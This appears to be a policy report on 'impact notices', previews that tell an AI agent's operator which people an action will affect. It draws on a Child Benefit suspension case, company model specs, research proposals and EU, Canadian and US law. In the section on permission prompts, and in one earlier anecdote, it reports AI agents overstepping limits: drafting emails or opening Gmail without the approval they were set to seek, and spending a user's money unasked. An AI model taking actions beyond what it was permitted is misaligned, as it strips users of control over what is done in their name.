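# Impact notices before AI tools act: telling users who will be affected

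## What is an impact notice, and what is it not?

An impact notice is a statement that an automated system shows the person in charge before it takes a consequential action. It lists the people or groups the action will affect, describes how, and indicates roughly how certain those effects are. The system then waits for a decision. Such notices matter most for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions, such as sending messages or changing records, with limited supervision. The person who instructs an agent and receives its notices is the operator.

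Few current designs tell the operator who will be affected. Most preview changes to files, money or messages, and the operator has to work out which people those changes will reach.

### The benefits case

Suppose a benefits officer has a list of 10,000 households that a data-matching program flagged as possibly ineligible. The officer tells an AI agent to suspend their payments. The agent could do it in seconds, but it stops to ask. A bare approval prompt, meaning a request to allow or refuse one pending action, might look like this:

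> Set payment_status to SUSPENDED for 10,000 records. Allow / Refuse

An impact notice for the same action might look like this:

> This action stops the next payment to 10,000 households with about 18,000 children. In past reviews of similar lists, 40% to 60% of households turned out to be eligible, so expect 4,000 to 6,000 wrongful suspensions. Households in border districts are on the list at about twice the usual rate. An eligible household waits around four weeks for its money. Unknown: how many households have no other income. Suspend all / Suspend some / Refuse

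These figures are invented. Both texts describe the same database operation, and a reasonable officer could approve it after reading either one, since stopping wrong payments is a legitimate aim and the agency may accept the mistakes. But the officer who reads the notice knows that approving the operation will probably cause several thousand of them.

The case has a close real counterpart that involved no AI agent. Between August and October 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, suspended Child Benefit payments to 23,794 claimants because airline data suggested that they had left the country. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, examined the episode in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed 59% of those claimants, or about 14,000 people, as eligible and 38% as ineligible. There had already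 been signs of this in a pilot, where 39% of HMRC's enquiries did not end in a finding of ineligibility.

HMRC told the auditors that it used no automated decision-making. Staff made each suspension by hand, following guidance, yet thousands were wrongful. Any argument for impact notices has to start from the fact that having a person make each decision did not prevent these errors. If the notices help, it will be because of the information they give the person deciding.

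### Six steps

The place of the notice in a sequence of steps is part of its definition. In the benefits case the sequence runs as follows.

1. Propose: the agent settles on a specific action, with the 10,000 records attached, and holds it.
2. Estimate: software works out whom the action would affect and how, from the records, past outcomes and whatever else it can reach.
3. Disclose: the officer sees the result, including what the software could not find out.
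4. Decide: the officer approves, refuses or narrows the action, perhaps to the households with the strongest signs of having moved away.
5. Execute: the agent does what the officer approved and nothing beyond it.
6. Record: a log keeps the notice and the decision, and later the outcome, so that somebody can check the estimate against what happened.

A notice sent after the tool acts is only an incident report. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook on building agents, recommends that an agent pause when the user does not respond. Impact notices need the same default, because otherwise the tool would in effect treat a user's absence as consent.

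Most steps in a long task do not need a notice. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose agent, concludes that a preview matters most between preparing an action and executing it. The agent in the benefits case can compile the list and draft the letters without interrupting anyone, but it should stop just before the payments change. Even then, according to the same study, previews slow the agent down, and when a later action depends on the result of an earlier one, the agent may have to guess that result to produce a preview.

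### Four things people confuse with it

An impact notice is most similar to an approval prompt, and usually contains one. But an approval prompt can include a lot of detail about an action and still leave out the people it affects. The design in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has a plain-language summary of the action, a colour code for how easily the user could undo it, a panel with the agent's reasons, and buttons to approve, reject or modify. Its sample summary describes an email to a single recipient, so it happens to include the affected person, but a similar summary of an action on 10,000 database records would not include anyone affected.

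Researchers have also added other kinds of information to the prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four approval interfaces. The first is a conventional prompt, the second adds the action's exact arguments, and the third also adds the relevant policy and a chronological log of earlier steps. The fourth presents the same facts as the third but organizes them around their cumulative consequences, which are violations that build up over a chain of agent actions. A reviewer could understand these violations and still not know which people they would affect.

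*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which a language model checks each proposed action and decides whether a human must approve it. One criterion is whether the action could affect other users or outside entities in any impactful way. The model can answer only yes or no, so although a yes triggers an approval request, the check doesn't pass on who might be affected.

An impact notice also differs from an explanation of a model's output. An explanation gives the reasons for a flag or a score, while an impact notice describes what will happen to people if the operator acts on it. In the HMRC case, an accurate explanation would often have read "travel data show a departure and no return". That was true of people who had cancelled a trip at the last minute, because the data recorded intended journeys, and of people who flew out and came home by ferry. A claimant could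 still be eligible even if the explanation was accurate, and the explanation would not have described how a suspended payment affects a family.

A system-level impact assessment is a document on the likely effects of a whole system, written before the system is used. HMRC had an equality assessment of this kind, in which it accepted that the scheme would catch some eligible claimants, estimated that they would be under 1% of all Child Benefit recipients, and expected them to face a small administrative burden. Both the process and the data then changed. The pilot had included a check of payroll records, which removed people with a continuing UK job before HMRC contacted them. HMRC dropped this check for the full rollout because the temporary workers it had to use lacked the experience to do it. The period covered by the travel data also grew from 12 months to five years, which HMRC noticed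 only after the rollout had begun. The National Audit Office found that HMRC did not formally assess the risks of decisions such as dropping the payroll check.

An impact notice describes the batch that is about to go out, so it can in principle catch this kind of drift. When HMRC later ran a simplified payroll check, it automatically reinstated 5,327 payments, which gives a partial measure of what a notice could have caught. Much of the evidence was presumably already in HMRC's own systems when it suspended the payments. A notice could have warned of several thousand likely errors if it had drawn on payroll records, but it would have repeated the mistake if it had used only the travel data.

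Finally, an impact notice differs from a notice sent to the affected people themselves. When HMRC suspended claimants' payments, it sent them a letter asking for evidence of residence within a month. For people who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area, the letter ran to 14 pages with over 70 questions. Letters like this serve contestability, the ability of an affected person to challenge an action and have someone review it. An impact notice goes to the operator, so it helps with contestability only if the operator acts on it. An agency could show its officers excellent impact notices without telling the affected households anything. For its second rollout, from March 2026, HMRC changed the timing so that claimants get a month to prove eligibility before any suspension.

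### The people in the picture

In agency law, the body of law on people who act for others, a principal gives authority, an agent acts on it, and a third party does business with the agent. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, argue that computer science has neglected the third party, because its standard model contains only an agent and the person who programs or uses it. Their concern is mainly commercial. For example, a seller should be able to find out whom an AI agent is buying for.

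Impact notices need a broader notion of third party, because most of the people an action harms never deal with the agent. Here, a third party is anyone affected by an action who neither ordered it nor uses the tool. In the benefits case, the officer is the operator. The claimants whose records the agent changes are the direct subjects, and they are third parties too. Other third parties don't appear in the payments table, such as the children, a landlord waiting for rent, and the staff who answer the phone (HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about its first rollout). Direct subjects are easy to count because the database query returns them, but finding everyone else takes inference. A notice that covers only the direct subjects will look more complete than it is.

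An affected group is a set of people who share a trait or situation and bear the effects of an action, whether or not they use the tool. An action can affect a group without anyone singling it out. HMRC's data matching was more likely to flag eligible people in Northern Ireland because some of them flew abroad but came home through Ireland and across the land border, so no flight record showed their return. An officer reviewing these cases one at a time might never see the pattern, because it shows up only when someone counts the whole batch.

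### Oversight and how it fails

Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person understand, check, stop or reverse what an automated system does. A person may approve each action before it happens, monitor the system while it runs and step in when something looks wrong, or only have the power to stop it. These forms are not interchangeable, but consumer products mix them. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, the help page for the company's personal agents, users choose what the agent can do alone, review its work, and can pause it at any time.

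Impact notices belong with approval, and HMRC's weekly figures illustrate why monitoring is a weak substitute when an action takes effect at once. As calls from claimants mounted, HMRC became aware around mid-October 2025 that it needed to act. It still opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning October 20, the most in any week of the rollout, and stopped at the end of the month. That process was spread over three months and had people at every step, whereas an agent could suspend all 10,000 households in the invented case before the first of them called. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had already warned that agents without a human in the loop may take several consequential actions in quick succession, with significant effects before anyone notices.

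Approval has its own weaknesses. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. The benefits officer shows it by treating the flagged list as a list of cheats, and could show it again by trusting the notice's range of 4,000 to 6,000 without asking where it came from. Habituation is the fading of attention to a message seen repeatedly. By the fortieth notice of the week, a habituated officer no longer reads the estimate.

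Users already pay too little attention to ordinary approval prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 software developers who use AI coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. These results are self-reported, and the sample was not designed to be representative. The prompts also concerned actions such as running commands and reading files, and did not mention affected people.

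### Where the idea comes from, and why it matters now

One of the idea's two older sources is the impact statement in public administration. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement of environmental effects before taking major actions that would significantly affect the environment. Governments later extended the approach to other subjects, including equality. People have long disputed whether such statements change decisions.

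The other source is the dry run in software, which works out what an action would change without carrying it out. Make, a tool from the 1970s for building programs, has an option that prints the commands it would run without running them. Some modern tools for managing servers list everything they are about to create, alter or destroy, and wait for approval. A dry run takes seconds and covers the specific action about to be taken, but it describes effects on files and machines. Impact statements can cover effects on people, but as government documents they take much longer to prepare. An impact notice is meant to tell the user, as quickly as a dry run does, which people a specific action would affect.

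When people began asking for something similar from AI agents, they worried first about the user. In *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers*, Joshi (2025) asked how developers make sure that agents accurately report what they plan to do, and how developers decide which actions need approval. Her example was an early OpenAI agent that reportedly spent $31 of its user's money on a dozen eggs when the user had only asked where to find the cheapest ones nearby.

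AI agents now act for millions of people, and their actions increasingly affect others. Meta launched a personal agent, Muse, in September 2026. It can send emails, fill out forms and negotiate for its user (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). By October there were complaints on behalf of people who had never signed up. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, described the risk that the agent's memory would fill with information about users' friends, family and contacts.

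On December 2, 2026, OpenAI brought its own agents, called Dots, to its $20-a-month plan worldwide. They keep working between conversations, and in the US they can check out in online shops. Keverenge (2026) notes in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that users still approve every purchase. That protects the user's money. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* also describes everyday tasks a Dot might do. In one example, it finds that a recently bought television has become cheaper and starts a refund request once the user approves. In another, it spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event the user is organizing and helps rearrange the shifts. The announcement mentions no approval step for the shifts, though rearranging them changes the volunteers' weekends.

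## What have designers and AI developers proposed?

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes a rule that bears on cases like the volunteers' shifts. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the model should prefer approaches that cause little disruption, both to the user and to people who don't use the product. A model that followed this rule would look for the rearrangement that moves the fewest volunteers, but the rule would not require it to tell the organizer whose weekends are about to change.

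Most proposals for AI agents stop at about this point, largely because their designers wanted to protect the user from the agent. A proposal from British trade unions is very different because it starts with the people affected.

### OpenAI's two rules for agents

In December 2023, OpenAI researchers Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, which proposed safeguards for the industry to discuss. They suggested that some actions should need a person's approval, that users should be able to follow what an agent is doing, and that someone should always be able to interrupt it. In unclear cases, they suggested that the agent default to the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal. OpenAI added two rules for agents to its Model Spec on September 12, 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

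One of OpenAI's rules requires the model to act within an agreed scope of autonomy. Before a long task, the model and the user agree on which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI compares this to a consulting firm submitting a scope of work. For example, when a user asks for a business trip to London, the model asks them to confirm the flights, three nights near Canary Wharf, a $4,000 budget, and 24 hours to finish booking.

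The October 2025 text also suggests how to store such an agreement so that software can check and enforce it. The sample record has five fields:

- `allowed_tools`
- `latest_time`
- `max_cost`
- `tool_constraints`
- `additional_details`, which takes free text

Every scope also needs a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the model stops acting until the user confirms a new scope. Any agents the model delegates work to must stay within the same limits.

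None of these fields is meant for recording who will be affected. In the benefits case, a record could limit the agent to the payments database until six o'clock and still permit all 10,000 suspensions. The cost limit wouldn't help, since stopping payments costs the agency nothing. The officer could write "ask me before more than 500 households lose a payment" in the free-text field, which would be a good trigger for an impact notice, but an officer who thinks to write that has already seen much of the problem.

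OpenAI settled so much in advance because, if the scope is too narrow, the user has to keep confirming trivial actions and may fall into the habit of confirming everything. Anyone proposing more notices has to address this problem. But an agreement made at the start can only cover what people know then, and nobody knows how many eligible households are on the list until the agent has compiled it.

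The other rule, to control and communicate side effects, applies while the agent works. OpenAI's examples of side effects include spending money, sending emails, deleting files, changing outside documents and gaining new permissions. Under the rule, the model should keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones, and avoid "bad surprises", which OpenAI defines as lasting negative outcomes that the user might not have intended. Before an irreversible step, the model might back up data or do a dry run.

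Whether an effect counts as a bad surprise depends on what the user intended. An effect on somebody else counts if the user would not have wanted it, so the several thousand wrongful suspensions in the benefits case probably qualify. If the officer knows about them and goes ahead, they no longer count, although they will still surprise the households. This is a defensible rule for an assistant, but it mainly protects the user's intentions.

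OpenAI's example of the rule has the same focus. A user asks the model to clean up an email account by unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting promotional emails from the last six months. A model that follows the rule warns that both steps could be hard to undo. It offers to list the newsletters before unsubscribing and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them, and asks if the user agrees. A model that breaks the rule starts deleting emails without checking first.

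This preview is good and well timed, but everything at stake belongs to the user. An agent that copied this behavior in the benefits case would warn the officer that suspensions are hard to reverse, offer to show the 10,000 records, and perhaps suggest a temporary hold. The officer would learn much more about the database operation than about the children in those households.

### What changed in October 2026

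The release notes for the December 2025 and August 2026 versions of the Model Spec list no changes to either rule. The October 29, 2026 version moved the rule on side effects from root level to user level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and quoted OpenAI's changelog, which calls the rule a "user-level principle".

Those levels determine who can switch a rule off. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation, including users and developers who build products on the model. Users and developers can override a user-level rule, but only with an explicit instruction. So as far as this rule goes, a developer can now tell the model to ignore side effects.

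Mowshowitz was sad to see the change, but reported that Opus, an Anthropic model, judged it to make no functional difference given what users could already do. That seems about right for effects on the user, who could always agree to a bigger budget or a riskier shortcut, but less clearly right for effects on other people. An organizer can waive a protection that exists partly for a volunteer whose shift moves, even though the volunteer has no part in the conversation. How much this matters in practice depends on OpenAI's other rules, which still include firm limits on serious harm. OpenAI also kept one related instruction at root level, under which the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even in what looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise.

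Other parts of the new version come closer to an impact notice. OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, and the two most relevant here are minimizing harm and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. A model can't do either without some idea of who those people are, so a model that follows these values will already have done part of the estimating that a notice needs.

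The model may not share this estimate with the user. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to "overlooked consequences", and lets it raise them when appropriate. The example is an angry email the user might later regret sending. An impact notice would appear at the same moment, but would also cover the email's effect on its recipient.

### Relying on the model's judgment

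OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the reason for the new structure is that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

Anthropic relies even more heavily on judgment in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Anthropic says that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and reversible. But it says pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay when Claude is about to take a potentially destructive action.

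Anthropic also pays more explicit attention to third parties. It says Claude should not harm or deceive them on behalf of the people it works for. When Claude weighs a possible harm, it should consider how likely and severe the harm is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it would affect and how vulnerable they are. With small changes, those considerations would make a decent template for an impact notice. But Anthropic intends them to guide Claude's decisions, and does not ask Claude to report the results in a standard form. Users may well learn some of the results anyway, because Claude should flag a course of action that seems mistaken and volunteer information they would probably want.

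The main weakness of leaving notices to the model is that it may omit a warning because it has already made the judgment the warning was supposed to inform. Suppose the agent in the benefits case reasonably decides that 10,000 suspensions are acceptable because the agency has a legitimate aim and an appeals process. It may then not mention the children, and the officer gets no warning. A fixed requirement to show the numbers whenever they exceed some threshold would avoid this, but it would also produce notices that nobody needed.

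Enforcement is also up to the companies. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec and tests whether they do. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that models can fall short of the Spec because training can lag behind the text, can accidentally teach the wrong behavior, and can't cover every situation that comes up in real use. OpenAI published a set of tests with the article so that others could see how well its models comply. These tests can reveal that a model fails to mention side effects, but an affected person can't use them to demand anything.

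The same article notes that the Model Spec describes the model, not the whole product. A developer could therefore also build the notice into the software around the model, so that it appears whether or not the model would have produced one.

### Regulating what the user sees

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, argue that governments should regulate the user interfaces of AI agents. Many such rules already exist outside AI. Several countries require an unsubscribe link in marketing emails, and others require websites to ask for consent before they collect certain data. Regulating the interface also forces changes to the agent itself. If the law requires a working pause button, the developer has to build an agent that can pause.

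To find out what regulators might require, they examined 22 agentic systems that were publicly available, drawn from research papers, commercial releases and open-source projects. They grouped the interface elements into six patterns:

- a visible trace of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions
- controls that let the user interrupt the agent or take over
- a "watch mode", in which the user has to supervise while the agent handles something sensitive, such as a bank's website
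- rules that the user can set, including when the agent must ask for approval
- a memory that the user can inspect and edit
- a display showing that the agent is working in a sandbox, meaning an isolated computing environment, and whether the sandbox is still intact

None of these proposals shows the user whom else an action will affect. A visible plan comes closest, since a step like "email all 300 tenants" happens to mention the tenants. The user could also write a rule requiring approval for any action that reaches more than ten people. Both help the user notice that other people are involved, but the user still has to work out what will happen to them.

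Even so, one of the paper's recommendations is a good argument for impact notices. Feng and colleagues want regulators to start with the patterns that developers have the least reason to adopt on their own. Many developers already show an agent's reasoning because users like it, while few show the condition of the sandbox. Impact notices should rank high by that test because they slow the user down and much of the benefit goes to people who aren't customers. A developer who drops them will probably get fewer complaints from users.

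The paper also gives grounds to object that an interface can meet a requirement and still defeat its purpose. When European privacy law led websites to ask for consent, many adopted "dark patterns", designs that steer people toward the choice the company wants. An agent could likewise nudge its user toward approval. Feng and colleagues therefore want policymakers to test the effects on real users and outside evaluators to check that each required element works.

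Checking an impact notice would be harder than checking a pause button. An evaluator can press the button and see whether the agent stops. To check a notice, the evaluator has to find out whom the action affected, which may take months. A law that only required some statement about affected people would encourage developers to put a true but uninformative line, such as "this action may affect customers", on every prompt.

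### How agents ask for permission now

A notice also needs a permission prompt to appear in, and current agents are inconsistent about when they show one. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users control what an agent may do, then tried five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026. Newer models have come out since, so the products may have changed.

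Twelve of the 21 proposals save users work by reducing the need to spell out permissions, and five of those use the request and its context to predict what the user would allow. Designers have good reason to do this, because people who get too many prompts tend to grant more than they should. Impact notices give users more to read, so they are compatible with this aim only if they are rare. For example, an agent might handle hundreds of routine permissions automatically and interrupt its operator once, before the payments stop.

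The review also sorted the proposals by the danger they guard against. Six didn't define one. Most of the rest covered agents that someone had tricked with malicious instructions hidden in a web page or email, or that had made things up. They typically aimed to stop the agent from leaking data or straying from its task. Only one system, GuardAgent, dealt with malicious users. If an agent suspended 10,000 payments on an officer's orders, most of these systems would count that as a success, because the agent leaked nothing and did its task. The categories that Michael and Roesner use to compare the systems don't cover effects on other people.

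The commercial agents tended to ask for approval either almost always or almost never. In ordinary chats, ChatGPT asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. In its agent mode, where it controls a remote browser, they could not set any permissions, and it opened Gmail without asking. Users would soon stop noticing an impact notice in ordinary chats, and they would never see one in agent mode.

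Anthropic's Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude still created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A draft does no harm, but an impact notice attached to the approval prompt won't appear if a model treats the prompt as unnecessary, and the user may not find out.

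Michael and Roesner want products to disclose when a language model makes these decisions. They also see value in deterministic enforcement, where ordinary code applies the rule the same way every time. Impact notices could combine ordinary code with a language model. Code can count the records in a pending operation and stop it above a fixed number, regardless of the model's confidence. A language model can then help describe who those records are about, which fixed code does badly.

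No deployed tool appears to name the affected groups before each consequential action. The two surveys are reasonable evidence for this, though neither was designed to find such a tool, and both could easily have missed a specialized product inside a bank or a government agency. Newer consumer agents have better controls than the ones in the surveys. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users can set and a separate check before a Dot acts. A notice would fit naturally in that check, but OpenAI presents these controls as ways to protect the user's information and leave important decisions to the user. The Cumulative Consent Ledger, a research design that organizes approval requests around cumulative consequences, can also leave out the people affected.

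### Starting from the people affected

In 2024 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation that represents most British unions, published a model law on employers' use of AI for high-risk decisions such as hiring and dismissal. Its Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill would require employers to assess the risks to workers and consider workers' concerns at least a month before the high-risk decision-making begins. It would also give workers the right to an explanation of such decisions and the right to have a person reconsider them.

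Suppose a warehouse wants an AI agent to assign shifts to 400 people. Under the bill, the workers would hear about the system a month ahead and could object to it. The manager who approves next Tuesday's schedule would get no new information when approving it. In this report's terms, the bill calls for a system-level impact assessment with consultation and supports contestability, but it does not call for an impact notice.

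It could make impact notices much better, however, because software is poor at discovering effects that nobody has recorded but much better at counting them once somebody has described what to count. The warehouse's software may have no record of who looks after a parent on Wednesdays or who depends on the last bus, but the workers know, and a month is long enough to ask them. Similarly, almost anyone in Northern Ireland could have warned HMRC about journeys home across the land border. If someone had asked, the agency could have looked for people making those journeys in every batch before it suspended a payment.

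Consulting the people affected is not always practical. Warehouse workers can be reached through their employer and sometimes a union, but Child Benefit recipients are scattered, and the people an agent emails on a user's behalf may not know the agent exists. A month's delay is reasonable for a new scheduling system but unreasonable for a single email. For small actions by personal agents, a notice to the user is more or less the only practical safeguard.

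### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it would show | To whom | When | Who enforces it | Does it name affected people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of autonomy, OpenAI | Sub-goals, acceptable costs and side effects, points at which to pause | The user | Before a task begins | OpenAI, through training and product design | Only if somebody adds them as free text |
| Side-effects rule, OpenAI (October 2025 text) | Steps that are hard to undo, and safer alternatives | The user | Before the action | OpenAI, through training; since October 2026 users can override the rule | Not required, though the model should limit disruption to non-users |
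| Claude's constitution, Anthropic | A request for confirmation, and any concerns the model has | The person instructing the model | Just before a potentially destructive action | Anthropic, through training | Left to the model's judgment |
| Interface rules, Feng and colleagues | Plans and actions, memory, state of the sandbox | The user | Mostly while the agent works | Regulators, with outside evaluators | No |
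| Open permission decisions, Michael and Roesner | When and how a language model decides what to allow | The user | Whenever it makes such a decision | Developers, voluntarily | No |
| Model bill, TUC | Risks that an AI system poses to workers | Workers and their unions | At least a month before high-risk decision-making | Courts or tribunals, if it became law | Yes, but for a whole system and not for each action |

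## What does the law require before an automated action?

OpenAI and Anthropic can rewrite their own rules at any time, and the TUC's bill is only a model, but some laws on automated decisions are binding. These laws differ in whether a duty applies to a whole system or a single action, and in who receives the information.

Most of the newer AI laws apply to whole systems. An organization has to write an assessment before it starts using a system, then send it to a regulator or keep it on file. Duties that apply to a single action mostly require telling the affected person, often afterward. An impact notice would tell the operator before the action. None of the laws below clearly requires that, though some researchers think one EU rule comes close.

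### Naming the affected groups once

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies many of its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or revoke them. An agent built to suspend benefit payments would probably count as high-risk. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, the organizations that use it.

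Under Article 27, public bodies and some private deployers, such as lenders that score people's credit, must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to *Article 27* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, name the categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect, and set out the specific risks of harm to them. It must also describe its human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

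This impact assessment covers the system as a whole and contains much of what an impact notice would. The deployer reports the results to the national regulator that enforces the Act, and public bodies also put a summary in an EU database. But Article 27 doesn't require anyone to show the assessment to the officer who approves the suspensions or to make a new count for each batch.

If a deployer considers that something in the assessment has changed, it has to update the assessment. But it can't do this for a change it hasn't noticed, and HMRC was slow to notice how much its travel data had grown.

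While the Act was still a draft, nine civil-society organizations proposed nearly the same wording about affected groups in EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*. They also proposed requirements that Article 27 does not contain. If a system posed a particular risk to a group, the deployer would have had to notify that group's representatives before using the system. Equality bodies and other interested organizations would have had six weeks to respond, and a deployer that could not find adequate ways to reduce the risks would have had to abandon the system.

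EU countries may be able to require more than the AI Act does. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, a law journal article, argues that Article 27 sets a minimum and that national authorities can examine public-sector systems more rigorously. If so, a country could presumably make its benefits agency repeat the assessment for every large batch. The article also argues that the EU has fully harmonized the duties of providers, which would leave countries less freedom to make software companies build a notice into their products.

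### What Article 14 requires, and what some researchers read into it

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override the output, and stop the system. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

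The article doesn't mention telling overseers whom an action will affect. A benefits officer with a good manual, an override and a stop button could have everything the article lists without knowing about the 18,000 children.

The EU AI Act requires human confirmation before an individual action in only one area, remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

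*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that overseeing an agent under Article 14 calls for documentation of how the agent reasons, how autonomous it is, whether it keeps learning, how oversight interacts with that learning, and "the impact and consequences of performing the specific action". This last item covers downstream effects on people and the consequences of not acting, such as disrupted operations or a missed deadline.

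This reading of current law comes closest to requiring an impact notice, but it is the researchers' interpretation and can be contested. Article 14 mentions neither downstream effects nor the consequences of inaction. When the researchers wrote, in April 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents, and most of the technical standards that will spell out the Act's requirements were confidential drafts. A provider could argue that it documents the impact well enough with one sentence in the manual warning that a wrongly stopped payment can cause hardship. The words "specific action" count against that argument, but even detailed documentation need not be on the screen when the officer decides.

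Whatever the law turns out to require, an impact notice would be more useful if it also said what happens if the action is refused. The sample notice in the benefits case leaves this out. By its figures, refusing the action would mean continuing to pay 4,000 to 6,000 ineligible households, and the officer needs this number as much as the number of wrongful suspensions.

Nannini and colleagues think the provider's risk assessment determines whether a person should approve an action first, watch it happen, or review it afterwards. Prior approval is necessary when an action is so hard to reverse, or so serious for people's rights, that the remaining risk would otherwise be unacceptable. They doubt that a marketing email would meet this test. Suspending 10,000 payments might, although the agency could argue that the suspension is reversible because it can make the payments later.

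They also worry that waiting for approvals will slow work down and tempt organizations to cut oversight. They propose that the agent continue any work that doesn't depend on the action awaiting approval. In the benefits case, it could keep checking payroll records while the suspensions are on hold.

### What applies in December 2026

Articles 14 and 27 do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them. The stated reason is that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Both articles now apply from December 2, 2027, for the category that includes benefits decisions. Article 14 applies from August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI in regulated products.

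Public agencies may have longer to comply. A system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until someone significantly changes its design. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change, a date also given in FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The exemption covers the whole model line, so a company that sells its benefits agent to one agency in November 2027 could keep selling the same design to others. Agents change quickly, however, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether switching to a newer language model counts as a significant change.

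Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation after an individual decision has been made. The text in Holistic AI's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* covers decisions that a deployer based on a high-risk system's output and that have legal or similarly significant effects. People who believe such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Stanciu (2025), in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, describes this as the only right of its kind in the Act and gives its start date as August 2, 2026.

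The postponement did not move that date, because it covers three sections of the Act and Article 86 is not in any of them (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). But one of those sections contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a household that asked for an explanation today might have a right that no system yet triggers. It is unclear how a court would resolve this.

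For now, the more useful law in the EU is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It requires a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. It also gives people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Where an organization makes such decisions, it must tell people about the "envisaged consequences". This information comes close to the content of an impact notice, but it goes to the person whose data the organization processes and describes the processing in general rather than a particular batch.

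The word "solely" leaves a large gap. A rule like this would probably not have applied to HMRC's first rollout, because staff made each suspension by hand. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in 2023, when it held in *SCHUFA* that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A list of flagged households might also count if officers nearly always accept it. Nannini and colleagues report that the Spanish data protection authority's guidance on agents advises against letting an agent combine untrusted input, sensitive data and autonomous action affecting people unless a person oversees it.

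### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2020. Before using a system to make or support decisions about people, a department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publishes the results. The score places the system on one of four levels, depending largely on how long its effects last and how easily they can be reversed. Above the lowest level, the department must generally tell people beforehand that automation will play a part in the decision. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision.

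Reversibility is sensible to measure, but it can underrate short emergencies. A four-week suspension is temporary and the department can repay the money, so it might well score as level two, where a system can decide alone. But if a family misses a rent payment in the meantime, the effects may be much harder to reverse.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) traces how US federal policy has moved away from requiring notice. A 2024 memo required federal agencies to provide notice, a way to opt out, human review and appeals. Its April 2025 replacement, M-25-21, kept human oversight and appeals but dropped notice and opt-out. M-25-21 also requires an impact assessment before an agency uses "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply. The memo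 does not bind the state agencies that run many American benefit programs.

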